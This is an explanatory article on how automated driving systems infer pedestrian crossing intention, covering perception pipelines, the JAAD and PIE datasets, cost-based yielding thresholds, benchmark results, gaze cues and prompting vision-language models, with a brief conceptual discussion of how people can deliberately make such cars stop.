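# How driving systems infer what pedestrians intend, and how that inference can be manipulated

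## What pedestrian intention is and how a driving system acts on it

An automated vehicle is a car in which software does the steering, accelerating and braking. In a city, the software has to decide many times a minute whether a pedestrian is about to walk into the road and whether the car should slow down. Pedestrian intention is what the person means to do next: cross, wait, or let the car pass. Cameras cannot record an intention, so the system infers it from outward signs, and when the signs are unclear the car usually brakes.

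A woman is standing at the kerb of a two-lane street as a robotaxi, a vehicle that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board, comes towards her at 40 km/h. She may want the car to stop for her, she may be letting it pass before she crosses, or she may be waiting for a friend and have no interest in the road. *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022), a blog post by the American robotaxi company Waymo, uses nearly the same scene to explain why judging what a pedestrian intends is hard even for human drivers.

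### From the sensors to the brake

The first step is detection. The car's cameras record the woman as a patch of pixels, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, records a cluster of points from her body. A neural network classifies this data as a person and places a rectangle, called a bounding box, around her. Tracking then links the boxes from successive frames, so the system treats them as one person with a position, speed and direction.

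Pose estimation computes a pedestrian's body pose, the positions of her joints (keypoints), from camera or lidar data. The pose shows whether she is standing or sitting and what her hands are doing, which a bounding box does not.

Prediction comes next and has two common forms. A crossing prediction is an estimate of whether the pedestrian will step into the road in the next few seconds. A trajectory prediction is an estimate of where she will be during those seconds. The planner, the part of the system that decides whether to go, slow, stop or change lane, combines these estimates with the map, the traffic lights and the other traffic. If it decides to yield, meaning to slow or stop so that she can go first, a controller turns the decision into brake pressure.

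*From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) arranges the research on camera systems in much this order, with intent recognition as the last and most interpretive stage. Working systems don't follow these stages as neatly. Waymo, for instance, notes that its software can also recognise behaviour directly from camera and lidar data, without keypoints.

Errors at each step carry into the next. If the detector misses the woman, the predictor can't make a prediction about her. However, an error in one component's output (a model-level failure) does not always become an error in what the whole vehicle does (a system-level failure). One bad frame out of thirty may have no effect on the brakes. Estimates that keep changing are a bigger problem, because a car that acted on every change would brake and release for no reason visible to people on the street. *Diving Deeper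 Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) tested four models that make a series of estimates for each pedestrian. Accuracy on intention was between 72% and 77% when averaged over each series, but between 55% and 67% when a pedestrian counted as correctly judged only if every estimate in the series was right.

### Intention, action and trajectory

A person can intend to cross and still wait. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) measured this in *PIE*, using dashboard footage from Toronto. They showed short clips to more than 700 people and asked of each pedestrian, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Of the pedestrians who viewers thought intended to cross, 512 crossed in front of the car and 898 did not. Viewers thought another 430 had no intention of crossing. (The project's web page, York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset*,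 gives slightly different counts of 519, 894 and 429.) Nearly two thirds of the people who seemed to want to cross did not cross in front of the car. Some of them presumably held back only because the car kept coming.

These labels are the opinions of people who watched the clips. The viewers agreed closely with one another, but nobody interviewed the pedestrians, whose own answers would have been stronger evidence than the viewers' agreement.

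Movement alone can also suggest that a pedestrian intends to cross when they don't. Rasouli and colleagues give the example of someone at a bus stop who steps into the road to see whether the bus is coming. A system that only extrapolates from past movement may interpret that step as the start of a crossing.

The word "intention" is ambiguous in another way. *PSI* (2021), which presents another collection of annotated driving video, separates a general plan to cross the road from the immediate intention to stop or step out now, and reports that most datasets mix the two. The woman at the kerb may have planned to cross since she left home, but to decide whether to brake, the system needs to know whether she means to go in the next two seconds. Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary either. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes*, found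 that researchers used the names of the different prediction tasks interchangeably, and *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) still has to explain that an internal decision to cross differs from a forecast that the pedestrian will be on the road.

Rasouli and Kotseruba scored the same models on predicting intention and predicting crossing at different vehicle speeds. For the best model on crossing prediction, average precision (a score from 0 to 1) was 0.95 with the car at a standstill and 0.16 above 30 km/h. The same model's score on intention fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. Part of the drop in the crossing score arises because crossings made up about 79% of the samples at standstill and under 4% at the highest speeds, and random guessing would score roughly those percentages. Still, the contrast fits the idea that an approaching car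 strongly affects whether a person crosses but hardly affects whether they want to.

Correctly predicting that a pedestrian will cross is not enough to determine whether the car is in danger of hitting them, because that depends on their trajectory. Waymo describes pedestrians in San Francisco who wait at the very edge of the crosswalk, look as if they are about to walk in front of the car, and then pass behind it.

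### What each cue is worth

Schmidt and Färber (2009), in *Pedestrians at the kerb*, looked for measurements that would let a driver-assistance system predict a pedestrian's intention unambiguously. No cue now in use is enough by itself to do this.

Posture and head direction are the obvious cues to what a pedestrian intends. Waymo says that head direction often indicates where a person plans to go and that body orientation shows which way the person is already heading, but it gives no figures. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found that five crossing-prediction models relied relatively little on posture. The study scrambled one input at a time, swapping its values among clips, and measured how much accuracy each model lost. Scrambling the bounding boxes lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, the car's speed by 5, the image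 of the person's surroundings by just under 5, and body pose by only 1.3.

Posture may reveal more than these results suggest. The boxes in this dataset are accurate, but pose estimates become unreliable when a person is distant or partly hidden, as Azarmi and colleagues point out. The image of the surroundings also contains the person, so the models could still recover some of the posture from it after the researchers scrambled the keypoints. Waymo's *Pose Estimation*, a public research challenge, covers keypoint detection for people up to 25 metres from the vehicle, a distance a car travels in 2.3 seconds at 40 km/h. Waymo's own cars may not share this limit, but it shows how late detailed posture information can become available.

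Gestures are rare but can be decisive. In *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, a survey of the behavioural research, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) cite one study in which nearly 97% of pedestrians made no explicit signal to drivers, and about 63% claimed the right of way by stepping onto the road. The study's researchers also played down eye contact, but Rasouli and Tsotsos doubt that conclusion because the researchers had no accurate way to track gaze, and other work links eye contact to drivers being more willing to yield. A gesture can reverse what the rest of the body suggests. For example, a woman at the very edge of the kerb who waves the car on is not about to cross. Rezaei and Merat (2026) built a classifier that uses body pose to sort gestures into four classes: stop, go, thanks or greeting, and none. Hand position and speed of movement were especially useful for telling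 the classes apart.

Traffic signals and road layout affect what a person will do much more than what the person wants. A red light for pedestrians makes someone less likely to cross immediately but doesn't change their wish to cross. Someone standing near the road at a bus stop may just be waiting for a bus. Street width also matters, because people accept shorter gaps in traffic on narrow streets. Rasouli and Tsotsos report that, in general, pedestrians seldom cross when the approaching car is less than 3 seconds away and very likely cross when it is more than 7 seconds away. For a car at 40 km/h, those times correspond to 33 and 78 metres. Between those distances, the gap alone is a poor predictor of whether a pedestrian will cross.

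The car's own motion helps the system predict what a pedestrian will do, but it also changes what the pedestrian does. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) concluded from an experiment with approaching vehicles that people tend to interpret low speed as a sign of yielding. In the human data used in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), pedestrians started crossing sooner when the car began braking earlier and stopped farther from the crosswalk. A car that slows because a pedestrian might cross therefore makes crossing more likely.

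This loop contaminates the training data. Azarmi and colleagues found that a model given only the car's speed, with no information about the pedestrian, reached an AUC of 0.83. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random pedestrian who crosses above a random one who does not; guessing gives 0.5.) The model probably learned that the human driver slowed down for people who were going to cross, so its predictions depend on the driver's judgment. This is a weakness when the car's speed is a poor guide to what the pedestrian will do. In 17 clips the pedestrian crossed although the car was accelerating, and the best of the five models recognised 41% of those crossings, the worst 12%. Seventeen clips is a small sample, but a prediction would be most useful in these cases.

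### When the car should yield

Suppose the system has reduced this evidence to one number, p, the probability that the woman will cross in front of the car. It can miss a crossing that happens, or raise a false alarm by predicting one that doesn't. Researchers usually report recall, the share of real crossings that a model predicted, and precision, the share of predicted crossings that happened. Misses lower recall and false alarms lower precision. Neither figure reflects the fact that a miss can kill someone while a false alarm wastes a few seconds.

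*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) handles this by attaching a cost to each error, and the same reasoning gives a rule for yielding. Let C_hit be the cost of a collision and C_stop the cost of a needless stop. If the car drives on, the expected cost is p × C_hit. If it yields, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_stop, because the stop is needless only when she stays where she is. Yielding is the cheaper choice when

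p × C_hit > (1 − p) × C_stop

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C_hit + C_stop) > C_stop, and so the car should yield when

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_hit)

*Optimal Alarms* gives the example of a missed collision that is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at a collision probability of 1/11, or about 9%. That ratio is surely too low when the collision is with a pedestrian. An illustrative ratio of 1,000 to 1, which is not any manufacturer's figure, lowers the threshold to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

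Now suppose the woman is standing with her back to the road and p is 0.02%. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a collision as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 0.2 for driving on and almost 1 for stopping, so the car drives on. Then she turns her head and shifts towards the edge. If that movement is ten times as common among people about to cross as among people who are not, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten and p rises to 0.2%. The expected loss from driving on is now 2, so the car should yield, even though the odds are still about 500 to 1 that she will stay on the pavement.

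A car that follows this rule will stop mostly for people who were not going to cross, which is justified because hitting a pedestrian is so much worse than stopping needlessly. At the threshold, it makes about a thousand needless stops for every necessary one. The low threshold also makes it much easier to manipulate the car into stopping than into driving at a pedestrian. Someone can make it stop by raising its estimate that a person will cross by a fraction of a percentage point, but making it drive at a pedestrian requires lowering that estimate to nearly zero.

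Taken literally, though, the rule is too cautious for any city. In the Toronto footage, Rasouli and colleagues found two people who crossed although the viewers had seen no intention to cross, against 430 who had no such intention and did not cross. That is a rate of about 0.5%, five times the threshold, though it rests on only two events. A car with this rule would stop for nearly everyone near a kerb. Robotaxis could not operate that way, and they don't need to, because they can keep revising a decision that the formula treats as a single choice between going and stopping. As long as the car can still stop comfortably later, it can slow down and collect more frames. From 40 km/h, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about 21 metres, so the choice becomes urgent only near that distance. Not every crossing in front of a moving car ends in a collision, which also reduces the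 expected harm of going and raises the threshold. The rule also assumes that a model's output of 0.1% means one case in a thousand, and a dataset of 1,842 pedestrians is far too small to check that.

Different parts of one vehicle can fall at different points on this scale. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup brake for sudden intrusions that the main system cannot process in time. In trials with crossing traffic, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 cases (about 1.1%) and failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (about 24%). That miss rate would be indefensible in a planner, but it is tolerable in a last-resort brake, assuming the main system has already dealt with every pedestrian who was visible for longer.

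### Three ways to stop a car on purpose

A low threshold protects pedestrians, and it also gives people a means of stopping a car deliberately.

The simplest manipulation is to stand in the lane or step off the kerb. The system detects the person correctly, and the car stops as it should. In 2018, Rasouli and Tsotsos warned that people might do this to force driverless cars to change route or to interrupt their operation. In a longer review from the same year, *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, they compared it to the way people had kicked or pushed over some robots in shopping malls. They suggested that a car that understood such people's true intention could act accordingly. That may help the car choose another route or call for assistance, but even a perfect reading of the person's motives would not permit it to drive on. Researchers now study the resulting standoff as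 a game of chicken, as in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026).

Real movement or real objects can also mislead the system. The sensors measure them correctly, and the error arises in prediction or planning. For example, someone walks briskly up to the kerb with no wish to cross, or leaves a harmless object at the roadside, and the planner treats the person or object as about to enter the lane. Semantic denial of service means making a vehicle stop or give up its route by exploiting its driving decisions, without breaking into its software. The same errors also happen when nobody is trying to cause them, as with the passenger looking for a bus.

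False evidence acts earlier in the chain, when a picture or projection leads the detector to report a person or traffic sign that isn't there. Tracking, prediction and planning may then all work properly but respond to a pedestrian who does not exist. An adversarial attack, meaning an input designed to make a model err in a way the attacker wants, can use either false evidence or a real but misleading movement.

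If a man lunges towards the road with no intention of crossing, then pulls back, it is arguable whether a car that brakes for him has misread him or responded correctly. A reasonable test is whether an attentive human driver with the same view would also have had to brake. If so, the car made no mistake, and it would have had to brake even with a better predictor.

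## Predicting a crossing from body pose and gaze

Researchers have trained their published crossing predictors mostly on two collections of dashboard video, JAAD and PIE. Each training example pairs a short clip of someone near the road with a label for whether that person went on to cross, and training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels. The model can learn only from the people the cameras happened to film and the labels that annotators gave them.

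### The JAAD and PIE recordings

*Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), a dataset of ordinary traffic. The closest earlier dataset, from the carmaker Daimler, showed four people performing set movements on instruction. JAAD has 346 clips, 286 from Europe and 60 from North America, all filmed by cameras mounted below the rear-view mirror. Most last 5 to 15 seconds. The weather ranges from clear sky to heavy rain or snow, but only a few clips show the street at night.

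Annotators drew boxes around about 2,200 pedestrians. For 654 of them, who stood close to the kerb or seemed to intend to cross, they also logged behaviour over time: whether the person was standing or moving beforehand, how the person became aware of the car, and any response to it, such as stopping, speeding up, nodding or making a hand gesture. They labelled awareness as "looking" if the person attended to the approaching car for more than one second, and as "glancing" if it was one second or less. In dashboard video, annotators can usually see where a head is pointing but rarely where the eyes are, so both labels are probably closer to head direction than to gaze.

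The pedestrians with behaviour labels in JAAD were on average 6 to 20 metres from the camera. To stop gently from 40 km/h, a car should already be braking by the time a pedestrian looks as large and clear as most of these do, though many of the cars in JAAD were moving more slowly than that.

JAAD has no measurements of the car's speed, and most of its pedestrians with behaviour labels intended to cross. Rasouli and colleagues designed PIE to fix both problems. It contains six hours of continuous driving footage from downtown Toronto, in daylight and dry weather, with the car's speed, heading and location recorded for every frame. Annotators labelled 1,842 pedestrians as walking or standing, looking or not looking, and crossing or not crossing.

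To collect human judgements of intention, the researchers cut a clip of about three seconds for each pedestrian, usually ending 1.5 to 3 seconds before the possible crossing. The first and last frames froze for four seconds while a red arrow pointed at the pedestrian. Five people in a laboratory and ten online workers living in Canada or the United States judged each clip, giving 27,630 answers on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes.

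The intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the laboratory group and 0.93 for the online group. These figures describe the reliability of a group's average rating. Individual viewers agreed less, with 14 of the 15 choosing the same point on the scale in only about 17% of clips. For training, the researchers averaged the answers and rounded them to yes or no, so a person who viewers thought was slightly more likely than not to want to cross counts the same as one they were all sure wanted to cross. In ten clips the average fell exactly in the middle. The people in these clips were at the kerb or already in the road, but were busy with a phone or another person.

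A model that Rasouli and colleagues trained on these judgements reached 79% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.87. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.) Viewers thought that about 77% of the pedestrians in PIE wanted to cross, so a program that always predicted "yes" would be 77% accurate over the whole dataset and would also have an F1 of 0.87. The proportion may differ in the test videos, but the model's advantage over always predicting "yes" is probably small.

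### A pose model from 2018

Fang and López (2018), in *Is the Pedestrian going to Cross?*, used a five-step system to test how much a model could infer from the pedestrian's body alone, without information about the street or the car's speed.

The first two steps are detection and tracking. The tracker links the boxes around pedestrians across frames by comparing each new box with the expected position and appearance. It starts a new track after three matching frames in a row and drops a person who is missing for 30 frames, or one second.

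Next, a pose estimator fits a skeleton of 18 keypoints inside each tracked box. Fang and López kept the nine most stable: the neck, shoulders, hips, knees and ankles. These show whether the pedestrian is walking and which way the body faces, but they give the model no information about the head.

The fourth step turns the keypoints into numbers that don't depend on how far away the person is. The system divides all coordinates by the height of the skeleton, so ankles 60 pixels apart on a skeleton 200 pixels tall give the same value, 0.3, as ankles 30 pixels apart on one 100 pixels tall. For every pair of keypoints it computes the horizontal distance, the vertical distance, the straight-line distance and an angle. For every group of three keypoints it computes the three angles of the triangle they form. Nine keypoints make 36 pairs and 84 triangles, which gives

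36 × 4 + 84 × 3 = 396 numbers per frame

The system represents 14 frames, just under half a second, as 5,544 numbers. In the last step, it uses a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each vote, to turn these numbers into a probability of crossing. If the probability is above 0.5, the system classifies the pedestrian as crossing.

On a JAAD test set with equal numbers of crossing and non-crossing samples, the skeleton model was right 88% of the time with fourteen frames and 80% with one. A version that used general image features of the person instead of the skeleton was right 70% of the time with fourteen frames. Movement over time helped, and the skeleton captured it better than the image features did.

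However, the correct answer for each sample was whatever the person was doing in its last frame, so much of the 88% comes from recognising crossings already under way. To see how early the model could respond, Fang and López marked the exact moment of crossing in 23 further sequences. When people walked up to the kerb and continued into the road without stopping, the model predicted the crossing steadily before they stepped out. When people had been standing at the kerb, it became reliable only about eight frames, or a quarter of a second, after they started to move, so it was detecting the first step rather than predicting it. Twenty-three sequences are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is plausible, because the skeleton of a person standing still contains very little information about whether they will cross.

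In *Estimating Pedestrian Crossing States Based on Single 2D Body Pose*, Wang and Papanikolopoulos (2019) reduced the input further, to the same nine keypoints from one frame, and added a third category, walking along the road. This category matters when the car turns, because a person walking parallel to the car before the turn may be crossing in front of it halfway through. Their small neural network was right 81% of the time overall, but only 70% for people who were crossing, against 92% for people standing still. Many of the errors came from the moment in a stride when the legs pass each other, which looks like standing in a still image. The opposite error occurred when people standing at the kerb shifted their feet.

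In 87 sequences in which a pedestrian changed from one state to another, the network typically responded within one frame of the change, and in 41 it responded earlier. Wang and Papanikolopoulos take this as a sign that people make small preparatory movements before they set off, and they compare the network's speed favourably with human drivers' reaction times. But every test sequence contained a change, so the test does not measure how often the network would predict a step that the pedestrian never takes.

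### Adding the street and the car

Pose and gaze alone leave out most of what determines whether a person will cross. In their first experiment with JAAD, Rasouli and colleagues predicted crossings from whether people were walking and looking, and were right 39% of the time. Adding information about the street's width, crossings, signs and traffic lights raised this to 63%. In their examples, the model predicts that a person standing and looking at a zebra crossing will cross a narrow street, and that another person doing the same will not cross a wide one. Even with this context, the model did worse than always predicting "crossing", which would have been right for 74% of the pedestrians in the experiment (234 of 315).

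Later models take in more types of information and differ mainly in how they combine them. The inputs often include:

- the pedestrian's bounding box, whose changes in position and size over time indicate movement and distance;
- keypoints;
- an image of the person, sometimes with some of the surroundings;
- a segmentation map, in which a separate network has labelled every pixel as road, pavement, vehicle, person and so on;
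- the car's speed.

A recurrent network processes such inputs frame by frame and updates a running summary after each one. *Pedestrian Action Anticipation using Contextual Feature Fusion in Stacked RNNs* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2019) arranges several of these networks in layers. Complex visual information enters at the bottom, and simpler measurements, such as speed, enter higher up. Graph networks instead represent the joints of a body as linked points, so the knee's position between the hip and ankle is built into the model. Other graph networks link the different people and vehicles in a scene.

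Attention lets a model give some frames or inputs more weight than others. In PCPA, a model from 2021, a recurrent network produces a summary h_i after each of 16 frames. The model scores each summary by how well it matches the last one, using a matrix W that it learned in training, and converts the scores into weights:

s_i = h_16ᵀ W h_i

weight of frame i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_16))

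The weights add up to 1. If there were only three frames, with scores of 0, 1 and 2, their weights would be about 9%, 24% and 67%. PCPA then repeats the procedure across types of input, so it can give more weight to the image for one pedestrian and to the bounding box for another. *Multi-Modal Hybrid Architecture for Pedestrian Action Prediction* (2020) combines segmentation maps, local images and the movement of both pedestrian and car in a similar way.

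In *PIP-Net*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) added estimates of distance. A depth map of the whole scene lowered their model's accuracy from 88.3% to 87.7%, because the estimates were noisy and blurred the edges of objects. When they kept only people and vehicles and averaged the distance over each one, accuracy rose to 90.4%. Adding the motion within the pedestrian's bounding box raised it to 91.1%.

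### A common test for crossing predictors

Until 2021, nobody could say with confidence which of these designs was better. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) compared the test procedures of 14 earlier models and found little in common among them. Some models took a single frame as input and others took ten seconds of video. Several predicted only the next frame. Some researchers also tested on footage from after the person had stepped into the road, when the answer is easy, which raised the overall score and hid how well the models performed in the moments before.

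The benchmark uses the same training and test pedestrians for every model and gives each model the same 16 frames, about half a second of video ending one to two seconds before the pedestrian starts to cross. For people who never cross, the last frame in which they are visible takes the place of the start of crossing. This is practical, but it may give models an unintended clue, because someone about to leave the picture tends to be close to the car or near the edge of the image.

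Under these rules, the 2017 JAAD model was right for 59% of the PIE samples. The recurrent models that combined several inputs all reached between 81% and 83%, and Kotseruba and colleagues concluded that how the models combined the inputs made no significant difference. Their own model, PCPA, reached 87%.

The benchmark uses two versions of JAAD. One contains only pedestrians with behaviour labels, and the other adds bystanders, most of them far from the road. The table compares PCPA's results from Kotseruba and colleagues with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. That accuracy is calculated from the pedestrian counts for each whole dataset, and the test sets may have a slightly different mix of crossing and non-crossing pedestrians.

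| Dataset | Pedestrians who cross | Always giving the more common answer | PCPA accuracy | PCPA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 512 of 1,842 | 72% | 87% | 0.86 |
| JAAD, behaviour labels only | 402 of 648 | 62% | 58% | 0.50 |
| JAAD, all pedestrians | 490 of 2,580 | 81% | 85% | 0.86 |

PCPA did no better than chance at predicting which people near the kerb in JAAD would cross. Including bystanders raises the AUC to 0.86, but mostly because people walking along a distant pavement are easy to classify as not crossing.

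Overall accuracy went up, but the bystanders made the models miss more crossing pedestrians, which is the most dangerous error. Kotseruba and colleagues counted the crossing pedestrians that three models of different types all got wrong. The share was 3% when the models had trained on the smaller version of JAAD and 10% when they had trained on the larger one. The share that all three got right fell from 69% to 40%.

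On PIE, the accuracy of all the models fell by up to 20% as the time before the crossing increased from one second to two. A car at 40 km/h travels about 22 metres in two seconds, roughly the distance it needs to stop gently, so predictions made early enough for a comfortable stop are the least accurate. Accuracy also dropped for pedestrians less than 80 pixels tall in the image. It was nearly perfect for some of those who appeared largest, who were typically close to a car that had stopped or was barely moving.

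The best scores on PIE soon levelled off. *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?* (2021) reached 91% accuracy and an AUC of 0.91 with bounding boxes as the only input. Three years later, Azarmi and colleagues reported 91% accuracy and an AUC of 0.90 for PIP-Net, which uses seven inputs. PIP-Net missed about one crossing in six (recall 0.84), and about one in seven of the crossings it predicted did not happen (precision 0.85).

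These scores come from single half-second samples. When Rasouli and Kotseruba scored whole series of estimates instead, the rankings changed too. One older recurrent model was the most consistent from sample to sample, although another model beat it on most of the usual scores.

### Testing on unfamiliar streets

A robotaxi will meet pedestrians who look and behave differently from those in its training data. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) tested how well eleven models handle such differences. They trained each model separately on the PIE dataset and on the two versions of the JAAD dataset, then tested it on all three. They kept the number of frames and the types of input the same, and left out the car's speed because JAAD has no exact measurements of it.

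Every model did much worse when it was trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the other way round. Some did worse than random guessing weighted by the share of people who cross. Models trained on the larger version of JAAD did well on the smaller one, as expected, since the larger version includes it. The ranking from the ordinary benchmark also disappeared, and general-purpose video networks did about as well as models designed specifically for pedestrians.

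Gesnouin and colleagues also averaged the outputs of each model's three trained versions to approximate a system that had learned from all the available data. For PCPA, this average had an AUC of 0.69 on PIE, and the best of the eleven models reached 0.78. The test was still easier than one on entirely new data, because one of the three versions had trained on PIE. However, PCPA had lost its speed input, so unfamiliar streets explain only part of the fall from its benchmark score of 0.86.

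The study also measured calibration, meaning whether a model that is 90% confident is right 90% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages these gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. If a model is 90% confident about a group of 100 pedestrians and right about 80 of them, that group's gap is 10 percentage points. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, gave an average error of about 4 points when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and more than 8 points for the averaged models. An output typically off by several percentage points is too coarse for a yielding threshold of about 0.1%.

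A video network pretrained on a million sports clips was better calibrated than the same network trained from scratch, with a calibration error on PIE of 2.6 points instead of 20.5. Large amounts of unrelated video can apparently make up for some of the shortage of pedestrian footage.

Azarmi and colleagues later tested models on new streets and a different kind of car, using footage from Waymo's self-driving vehicles in which they had labelled the pedestrians. The models had been trained on other data. On the subset that needs only a front camera, PIP-Net's accuracy was 73%, down from 91% on PIE, and PCPA's was 62%, down from 87%. Of the 184 pedestrians in this subset, 129 did not cross, so always predicting "not crossing" would have been 70% accurate. PIP-Net did only slightly better than that, and all eight rival models did worse. PIP-Net's AUC of 0.71 shows that some of what it had learned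 applied to the new footage, though much less than its score on PIE suggests.

The sample is small, and Azarmi and colleagues were testing their own model against others. For PCPA and one other rival, they also report F1 scores higher than both precision and recall, which the usual formula does not allow. The general fall in accuracy is more trustworthy than the models' exact ranking, especially because Gesnouin and colleagues had found the same fall with different data.

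### Whether the model is reading the pedestrian or the driver

To find out what a model relies on, researchers remove one input and measure the loss. This is called an ablation. When Azarmi and colleagues took inputs away from a basic version of PIP-Net, accuracy fell as follows:

| Input removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bounding box | 8.6% |
| Car's speed | 3.8% |
| Body pose | 3.5% |
| Segmentation map | 3.4% |
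| Image of the pedestrian | 1.7% |

The bounding box was also the most important input in the experiment described earlier, in which researchers scrambled inputs instead of removing them. Azarmi and colleagues reported that pose mattered mainly in the last few frames before a person crossed, which fits the quarter-second delay that Fang and López found. Relying on the box also creates a security risk, because small changes in how a person moves can shift the prediction.

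The car's speed is harder to interpret. A human drove the car throughout PIE, so a model given its speed may be copying the driver's judgement, as the speed-only model described earlier probably did. Azarmi and colleagues cite *CAPformer* (Lorenzo, Alonso and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that models with other inputs also tend to learn from the braking instead of the pedestrian's behaviour when they are given the car's speed.

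The car's speed is also worth including because it influences whether pedestrians cross. When the car moves, a person standing still appears to grow and drift towards the edge of the image, and the model needs the car's speed to tell how much of this change comes from the person's own movement. When Rasouli and colleagues predicted where pedestrians would appear in the image over the next 1.5 seconds, adding a forecast of the car's speed reduced the error by about 10%, while adding the estimated intention reduced it by about 4%.

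An ablation cannot separate these uses, because it takes the speed away from all of them at once. Even without the speed, the driver's reaction may still be present in the data, because a pedestrian's box grows more slowly when the car brakes, and a model given only boxes could detect that. This might explain part of the 91% that a model achieved with boxes alone, but a direct test would need clips in which the driver did not react to a pedestrian who then crossed. The earlier experiment had a few such clips, in which the car was accelerating, and the results on them were poor.

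The distinction matters for an automated car because its own planner sets its speed, so the speed doesn't reflect a human driver's judgement. Suppose the car hasn't detected that a woman is about to step out, and so it keeps its speed. A predictor that learned from human driving could treat the steady speed as evidence that she will wait, giving the car even less reason to brake. If the car brakes for no good reason, the same predictor could raise its estimate that someone will cross and keep the car braking. The fall in accuracy on Waymo's footage, where software controlled the speed, is consistent with this problem but doesn't prove it, because the cameras, streets and frame rate also changed.

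### What a look towards the car is worth

Gaze helps predict a crossing because people who want to cross usually need to know whether a car is coming. Someone who stands at the kerb and watches the traffic is probably waiting to cross, and Rasouli and colleagues describe this behaviour as a strong indicator of an intention to cross. A person who has looked may also know the car is there, which makes them less likely to step suddenly in front of it.

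At close range, cameras can detect fairly well whether a pedestrian is looking. In the same JAAD study, a network given only the top third of each pedestrian's bounding box recognised looking with an average precision of 80%, compared with 75% when given the whole body. Many of its errors involved faces partly covered by clothing or sunglasses.

Whether this information improves crossing prediction is much less certain. Fang and López reached 88% without keypoints from the head, and they cite earlier experiments in which detecting the head did not help. In the 2021 benchmark, Kotseruba and colleagues found that pedestrians who watched the traffic were about equally common among easy and hard cases for the models. PCPA also correctly classified some people who were facing away from the car. None of these results isolates gaze completely, because body orientation and an image of the person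 carry some of the same information.

A look doesn't always mean that someone will cross, because people also look while they decide to wait. But assuming that someone who doesn't look won't cross is a more dangerous error. *Are They Going to Cross?* doesn't report how many of its pedestrians crossed without looking, but the PIE clips on which viewers were evenly split included people who had already stepped into the road while distracted. Wang and Papanikolopoulos cite American figures for 2017 in which 592 of 5,977 pedestrians killed, about 10%, had darted or run into the road. The figures don't record where these people were looking, but a system that waited for a look of more than one second would have had little chance of predicting many of these crossings.

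An example with invented numbers shows how a planner should treat a pedestrian who doesn't look at the car. Suppose that 3% of the people at a certain kerb are about to cross, and that 80% of those people look at the car first, as do 40% of the others. A look doubles the odds that a person is about to cross, which raises the probability to about 6%. If the person doesn't look, the odds fall to a third, because 20% of those about to cross don't look, compared with 60% of the others. The probability is then about 1%, which is still ten times the 0.1% threshold, so the car should be ready to yield whether or not the person looks.

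Gaze may be more useful for working out why someone is standing at the kerb. In one of the benchmark's examples, PCPA misjudged a pedestrian who was having a conversation. A human driver would see two people facing each other and talking, and would probably expect them to stay where they were. Keypoints and boxes for one person at a time leave out the other person in the conversation. Models that describe images in words are one attempt to recover that context.

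## Asking vision-language models what a pedestrian intends

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its training data includes millions of captioned pictures and a huge number of documents, mostly from the web, so it may have learned things about people and streets that no crossing dataset contains. JAAD and PIE together cover only a few thousand pedestrians, and their labels mostly record what each person did, not why. A vision-language model might recognise the conversation that misled PCPA.

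In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) make the usual argument for this approach, that specialised predictors struggle with unfamiliar streets, context and reasoning about causes. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar advantage in detection, where some models can find rare kinds of road user, such as people in wheelchairs, from a written description without new training examples.

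### Turning a clip into a question

Azarmi and colleagues gave four general-purpose models the same 16 frames of video that specialised predictors receive in the 2021 benchmark. They added a timestamp to every frame and drew a red box around the pedestrian. The simplest prompt was "Does the pedestrian in the red bounding box intend to cross the street?" Longer prompts added instructions to look at posture, limbs and body orientation. The longest also included a sentence about the car, for instance that its speed fell from 20 to 12 mph over the past half second.

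To find the best wording, they started with 13 versions of each type of prompt and had ChatGPT rephrase them. They scored every version on 365 clips, kept the best and repeated this for 40 rounds. The score combined two measures:

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × average log probability of the correct answer

The second term rewards a prompt when the model is confident in the right answer, and α sets the balance between the two.

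GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, reached 54% accuracy on these clips with the best basic question. Adding posture raised this to 62%, adding the car's speed as a number raised it to 64%, and describing how the speed had changed raised it to 72%. Prompts that split the task into steps scored well. Words such as "desire" and "feel" lowered the score, though they would hardly change how a human observer judged the same pedestrian.

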